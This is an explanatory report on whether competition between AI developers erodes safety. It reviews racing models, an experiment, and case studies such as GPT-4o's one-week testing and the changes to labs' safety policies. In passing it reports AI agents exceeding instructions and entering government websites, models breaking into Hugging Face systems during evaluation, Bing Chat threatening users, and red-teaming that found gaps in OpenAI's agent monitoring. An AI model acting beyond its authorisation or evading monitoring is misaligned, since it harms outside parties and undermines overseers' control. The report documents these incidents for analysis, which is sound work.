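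When every team's position is public, two strong teams that are nearly level will both cut safety sharply. A strong team that knows only its own capability feels fairly secure and takes few risks. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. But public information also lets a team that is far ahead see that it has less need to cut safety. This second effect outweighs the first in the third and fourth rows, where enmity is moderate and capability counts for less.

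Adding teams makes the public race more dangerous, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same two effects in a model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, but there public information is usually safer than private information. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the higher score always wins. If a small lead made victory only slightly more likely, a team that knew it was nearly level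 with a rival would gain less by cutting corners.

The models also differ on who takes the risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's safety matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind holds back until it has caught up. It does so less reliably when hostility is high and it is capable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up one kind of technology. In that model, when being first is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

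### A leader that misjudges its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that any information the teams have is accurate. But most of the evidence about who is ahead in AI is uncertain, and some of it is wrong. The following example goes beyond the paper by letting the leader be mistaken while the runner-up knows the truth. Enmity is again 0.5.

| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
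|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | leader | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | runner-up | 30–90% |

In the second row, the leader gives up three-quarters of its safety, although it would have won the race anyway. Its expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so cutting safety is a bad mistake even for a company that cares only about itself.

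The runner-up also loses, getting only 0.1 from a frightened leader instead of the 0.4 (half of 0.8) it would have received from a careful one. A follower in this model therefore has no reason to pretend to be close behind. Real followers do have a reason, because a high leaderboard score brings them customers and investors, which the model leaves out.

In the last row, the leader is overconfident and loses. The danger depends on what the runner-up expects. If the runner-up can see the leader has chosen 0.8, it needs to go only slightly below 0.7 to win, and the chance of disaster is about 30%. If it can't see the leader's choice and assumes the leader is cutting safety checks short, it will choose about 0.1, and the chance of disaster is about 90%.

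Believing that the race is closer than it is can be as dangerous as a race that really is close. Han and co-authors similarly think that talk of an AI race, "whether real or not", may lead some developers to cut corners. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect rival states to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power.

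The example takes the leader's belief as given. A sensible company would know that its estimate was uncertain and might hedge by choosing a safety level between 0.2 and 0.8, but its uncertainty would still reduce safety.

### Races that go on for many rounds

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be only once, whereas real companies release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and others start safely and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. The paper calculates how these strategies would spread among 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever is earning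 more.

If the race is short and the final prize is large, little else matters. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize, and so do two unsafe ones, who get it sooner if they avoid a setback. Their earnings per unit of time, as a fraction of the prize, are:

both safe = 1/2

both unsafe = (1 − risk of setback) × 1.5 × 1/2

Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind does better by being unsafe until the risk passes 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. At risks between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone were safe.

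Han and colleagues think regulation could do harm below the 33% threshold, because unsafe development then gives the higher average payoff. Their average counts only developers' payoffs, so including harm to the public would lower the threshold.

In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, so at a 60% risk of setback, the safe and copying strategies take over. The model also includes a chance that someone discovers unsafe work, which leaves the developer with no earnings for that round. In races of a million rounds, unsafe development becomes rare once either this chance or the risk of a setback is high enough.

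The objection that companies race repeatedly is therefore a good one if a decisive breakthrough is far away. But a company that expects such a breakthrough soon is effectively in a short race, however many models it has already released.

### Slowing down when rivals can't see

Two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine whether competitors could agree to slow down without a government forcing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to increase their capabilities, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. The model assumes no danger as long as the more capable firm stays behind safety research. Once that firm gets ahead, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that safety research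 keeps up.

The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − speed of safety research) × (gain from own progress − loss from rival's progress)

upper threshold = (1 − speed of safety research) × gain from own progress

In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The two danger thresholds are then 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the danger is too small to keep the firms pacing. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

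Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a disaster rate of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.40 by pacing and 0.345 by racing (in units of their starting profits). But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3396 if it slowed down until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it kept racing. It would keep racing for an extra 1.5%, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

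If the leader trusts the follower to slow down after catching up, it may pause and give up its lead entirely. This goes further than *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader uses its lead to work on safety but still wins. The leader pauses only if safety research isn't too far behind, because otherwise the wait wouldn't be worth it.

Hidden models make this harder. Suppose a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay. The rival can then race in secret and build up a lead before anyone responds, and the response comes too late to take the lead away. For disaster rates between the thresholds, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

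| Disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

The model's unit of time doesn't correspond to a number of months, so these figures can't show whether a six-week release lag is too long. They do show that openness matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms will race if they have too little to fear, even when they can see each other's AI models, and will slow down without seeing them if they have enough to fear.

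The model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it. If a system can cause a disaster before deployment, secret racing is more dangerous than the model implies. But it is also less tempting, because the developer takes on the risk before earning any profit.

In the other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development creates danger. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they can end up racing forever because neither gains by stopping alone, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm would like its rival to stop first, and with good monitoring it loses less by waiting to see whether that happens. When firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop at once, though that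 outcome returns if detection becomes faster still.

These results explain much of the disagreement about whether information about rivals is dangerous. When teams choose only once, they can use this information only to decide how hard to compete, but in a continuing race they can also use it to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a broken promise. AI companies are in a continuing race, so the later models probably describe them better, unless a company expects to win soon.

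### How much of the hurry comes from rivals?

Even a company without rivals would have reasons to hurry, since profits are worth more when they come sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these reasons from rivalry. Gan models three identical labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, so the labs can't cut it directly, but moving faster leaves it fewer months to make progress before each new level of capability.

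A lab accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces the total risk by enough. (Gan measures risk as disaster rates added up over time.) For a racing lab the required reduction is

number of labs × discount rate + value of a head start × (number of labs − 1) × prize share

The discount rate is 0.25% a month. A head start is worth 7.5% a month, so a lab a year ahead of a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. The prize is half of what the labs stand to gain. The required reduction is therefore 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A reduction of 0.25% would be enough if one rule bound all the labs and served their joint interest.

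The first term is larger for a racing lab because each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates. The second term comes from the contest for the prize and accounts for most of the difference.

| Situation | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start worth half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
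| Three labs, no advantage from being early | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% in the first row from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of a head start that would make the labs race at that speed, so the row isn't a prediction. Comparisons between rows are more informative, although they rest on the same assumptions. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the method. It is 91% if one removes the contest first, and 39% if one first makes each lab count all the risk it creates.

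Gan also tried requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but the labs raised the share they spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, which offset part of the benefit. Requiring more safety work can thus achieve less than expected if labs remain free to race. Restraint by one lab doesn't achieve much either, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

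If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the speed of the common rule. Gan notes that real open releases come late and leave out private research. Publishing findings is also different from publishing a lab's position in the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams hurry when they see that the race is close, while in this model labs slow down because none of them can win.

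### An experiment with people

People don't always behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 unit if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

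The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10% for some pairs, 60% for others and 90% for the rest. Losers ran no risk.

The races were designed to last nine rounds on average. In a race of that length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Participants still chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 56% of the time at the other two.

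The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from each of the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate difference.

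The rules may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. A player who made a single Unsafe move against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize. Over nine rounds at the highest maximum risk, that one move would carry only a 10% chance of a setback and raise expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Players therefore had a strong reason to try to finish just ahead, whatever the maximum risk.

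The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from differences between pairs.

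The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take more risks. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The claim may be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

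The experiment also cannot show how much competition itself matters, because every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that a real safety failure can harm people outside the race, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner. Both players could see each other's progress throughout. To test what happens when a leader misjudges its lead, researchers would have to hide the rival's progress from some players or show them a false figure.

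## Has competition in fact shortened safety checks?

Competition has probably shortened some safety checks, but the evidence that developers hurried is much stronger than the evidence that hurrying caused harm. No public case clearly supports all three claims in the usual accusation: that a check was short or missing, that a rival was the reason, and that someone suffered as a result.

Much of the evidence comes from employees who spoke anonymously or had just quit, and employees who are satisfied with the testing rarely contact reporters.

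### Bing Chat and Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

Within days, Bing Chat had threatened several users and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, saying that long ones could confuse the model. It also argued that it could only improve such a product by letting people use it.

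In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about this in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it and added that the board had later approved the test. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training.

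The evidence that Microsoft skipped the board because of Google is indirect. In March 2023, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run. The email shows how a senior manager thought about racing, but he sent it after the launch, so it doesn't establish why Microsoft had skipped the board.

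Google's case is better documented. The company declared its own "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that one tester had called Bard a "pathological liar" and another had asked Google not to launch it. Bloomberg based its report on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Some of Bard's scuba diving advice could have killed anyone who followed it. Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed AI products for risk, overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready.

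Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who chose a limited "experimental" launch with warnings. In both accounts, Google carried out the review and found serious problems. Competition seems to have changed how much risk the managers would accept, and a longer review might have made no difference.

### One week for GPT-4o

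OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. People familiar with the launch said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the *Post* that they had finished the tests in time, but that this was not the best way to do them. The company had adopted its testing rules only five months earlier, so some of the trouble may have come from inexperience.

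In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to take attention away from Google, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. A later analysis reportedly found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, nearly three months after the launch, rated this risk "medium", a level the company's rules allowed.

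This is the strongest single case that competition shortened a check. Two newspapers independently reported that the testing was rushed, a member of the testing team partly confirmed it, and the launch date is consistent with a competitive motive. If the *Journal*'s account is right, rushing also made the first results less accurate, although OpenAI's published rating would still have permitted the release.

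### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months for that model, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's eight sources, all familiar with OpenAI's testing, blamed pressure to keep up with competitors.

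OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the tested and released versions were basically identical.

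Outside testers partly confirmed the report. When OpenAI's o3 came out, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. Short outside tests have continued, and not only at OpenAI. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Comparing the days spent testing newer models with the months spent on GPT-4 exaggerates the decline in standards. GPT-4 was a large step beyond any earlier model, and its testers had to invent many of their methods. By 2025, testers could rerun existing tests, and companies were releasing smaller improvements more often. But while a computer can grade 10,000 chemistry answers overnight, it can't as easily keep probing a model until something unexpected turns up in the third month, as the GPT-4 tester described.

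The timing fits the theory that developers are more careful when they are far ahead. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and then led for about a year. By April 2025 a lead could last only a few weeks, and the tests were short. But two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and over the same period testing became more automated, the steps between models got smaller and commercial pressure grew. Competition was probably one important reason for the shorter tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change it explains.

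### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

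Google published a short model card about three weeks later, around the time OpenAI released o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had no published safety report for nearly all of its time at the top of Epoch AI's index. Experts complained that the card left out important results. In a fuller report that summer, Google disclosed that the model had reached a warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the level at which Google's rules call for stronger protections.

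Google published the model card late, but that doesn't show that it tested the model late. There is also little evidence that competition caused the delay. Google was releasing models much faster than it had before ChatGPT, but no employee or internal document has linked the late card to a competitor. The delay mattered because people were already using the model while outsiders couldn't check Google's claim to have tested it.

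### The "code red" of December 2025

The evidence about OpenAI's "code red" shows competitive pressure but doesn't show that safety checks were shortened. Nobody disputes that Google's Gemini 3 prompted Sam Altman's memo at the beginning of December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

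Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. This is plausible, because training and testing a frontier model takes longer than ten days. But a company can still move a release forward by a week or two at the end, when the last safety checks usually happen.

No one has shown that OpenAI dropped or shortened a safety check for GPT-5.2. The company published a safety report with the model, and the employees in the *Journal*'s account reportedly wanted time to improve it, which doesn't necessarily mean making it safer. The episode shows that a rival's release can change a company's priorities within days, but it is weak evidence that competition shortens safety testing.

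### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also written competition into their safety policies, which provide evidence that doesn't rely on anonymous staff. On 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Decoder reported that the update provided for automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. OpenAI also added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

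OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

The clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. For example, if one developer blocked 50% of dangerous requests and the others blocked 99%, each of the others could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the first. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges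 whether it is met.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Outsiders would probably know if it had, because OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic changed its policy more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer created a serious risk by passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

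In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's own explanation is the most direct documented link between competition and a weaker safety promise.

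Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the world could become more dangerous. The developers with weak protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

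The policy now contains three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that take the company past its threshold of doubled progress.

| When the commitment applies | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
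| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments leave a large gap, because neither requires any delay in the situation that most resembles a close race. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and is two months ahead of a careful rival and three months ahead of a careless one. The commitment for a clear leader doesn't apply, because Anthropic can't claim that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic also doesn't have to match the careful rival, because the other rival is careless.

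The commitments in Anthropic's safety policy also depend on how advanced rivals' internal models are, which companies rarely know. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. But even if a model crosses the "highly capable" threshold, the commitment for a clear leader doesn't apply unless the evidence about competitors is also clear.

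When nobody can tell who is ahead, OpenAI's requirements therefore stay in place, but Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply. OpenAI has to keep its requirements until it can confirm that a competitor has released something dangerous, and releases are easy to see. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, including about models they haven't released.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, and in its policy it promises to "strongly consider" doing so in other cases, though this is a weaker commitment than a requirement to pause. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. It must also publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse in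 private.

The change could also affect other companies. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If lawmakers copy what the leading companies already do, and competition leads one company to weaken a promise, the law could later require less of all of them.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

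Coxon had seen two competitors from the inside, so his testimony about their motives is valuable. Hubinger's agreement adds weight because he still worked there and had nothing obvious to gain. But the accusation is about the direction of the whole industry. In his opening statement, Coxon doesn't name a test that either company shortened, and a developer could complete every planned check and still be building something that nobody knows how to control.

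David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI about a month later bears more directly on safety checks. Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Over his three and a half years at the company, those 12 launches average one every three and a half months.

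Robinson also objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear power plants require. He repeated the charge that OpenAI's "culture is broken" in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

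OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This may well be true, but it doesn't address Robinson's criticism, because he objected to improving safeguards after each problem. A better defence is that some problems appear only when millions of people use a model, as Microsoft had argued about Bing Chat. This defence works best for small, reversible failures, and Robinson argues that future failures may be neither small nor reversible.

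Robinson's account is good evidence that a senior insider found the checks too hurried, but weaker evidence of why they were hurried. He blamed the culture, and competition is only one possible cause of that culture. A company without competitors might also rush from launch to launch, because its customers, investors and researchers all want the next model.

### Training runs that nobody monitored

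The best-sourced finding of 2026 is that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when two outside researchers began testing its internal monitoring system. OpenAI uses this automated system to watch what its AI agents do inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system for three weeks with deep access and also found weaknesses in it.

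Models attempt tasks during those runs, often with tools, so a model could misbehave long before anyone tests it for release. Checks on only the finished model would come too late to catch this.

OpenAI corrected the problem. It announced in October that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

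Outsiders with access are much better witnesses than anonymous employees, and OpenAI let them in and acted on what they found. But they didn't establish why the monitoring was missing. Engineers might have put it off because they were racing a competitor, or because they thought a sealed-off computer was protection enough. A missing check is evidence of competition's effect only if something shows that the company would have built it without that pressure.

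### Releases that companies held back

Competition does not always stop developers from delaying a model that is ready to sell. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but also did things it was not authorised to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

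OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively. OpenAI has also told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But by November it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the setback lasted only weeks.

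The delay shows that a safety check can stop a release even when rivals are close. It also fits Robinson's description of trial and error, because OpenAI slowed down mostly after something had gone wrong or a test had shown warning signs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI attributed its slower pace to a July security incident at Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The September pause followed the disclosures about OpenAI's agents.

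On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

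If Anthropic is three months ahead and its rivals don't slow down too, the delay halves its lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones.

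News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Lotz described a delay in pretraining, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz also listed pausing launches among the company's voluntary steps, so both reports may be right. The difference matters for the race because only a delay in training slows the company's own progress.

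Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage, although rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating that weekend. One morning's trading can't show that caution benefits a company, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that delays always lower its share price.

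Other restrictions are weak evidence of how companies respond to rivals because the government asked for them. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic restricted Fable 5 that month, also after official pressure. It had earlier limited Mythos Preview voluntarily, though a shortage of chips may have made that decision easier.

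Competition can improve safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top, but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He says Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead to stay true to its mission.

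Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He suspects some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, having them doesn't make up for speeding up the race to superintelligence.

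Amodei's mechanism is believable for practices that a job candidate can see, such as publishing a risk report or giving outside evaluators access. It should work less well for how long a company runs a test or how it monitors a training run, because outsiders usually learn about these only from a leak or an audit. These are also the easiest checks for a company in a hurry to cut.

### Was anyone hurt?

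The evidence that rushed releases caused harm is much weaker than the evidence that companies rushed them. Bing Chat upset people, but there is no well-documented case of lasting injury. The best-known loss from Bard was to Google. After an advertisement showed the chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A fact-checker could have prevented that, but tests for dangerous capabilities would not have.

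The most serious allegation concerns GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and that the company had rushed the model's testing to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. The complaint is rare in alleging that competition shortened testing and that harm resulted, but the link between the short testing and the death is uncertain. The tests that OpenAI reportedly squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons. They weren't designed to find out how the model would treat a distressed teenager over months of conversation, and OpenAI had updated the model several times since the launch. The stronger criticism may be that OpenAI didn't test enough for this kind of harm, regardless of how quickly it tested.

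In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke into another organisation's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them, before any release. Longer testing would have given the models more time in the same poorly contained environment. Stronger containment and closer monitoring might have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI added both afterwards. Only OpenAI's own records could show whether it would have added them sooner if Anthropic and Google had not been close behind.

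## What would let outsiders judge the gap, and at what cost?

Outsiders could settle most arguments over who is ahead if they knew when each company's staff could first use its best model, and how that model scored on a test run under the same conditions for every company. No company regularly publishes both. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

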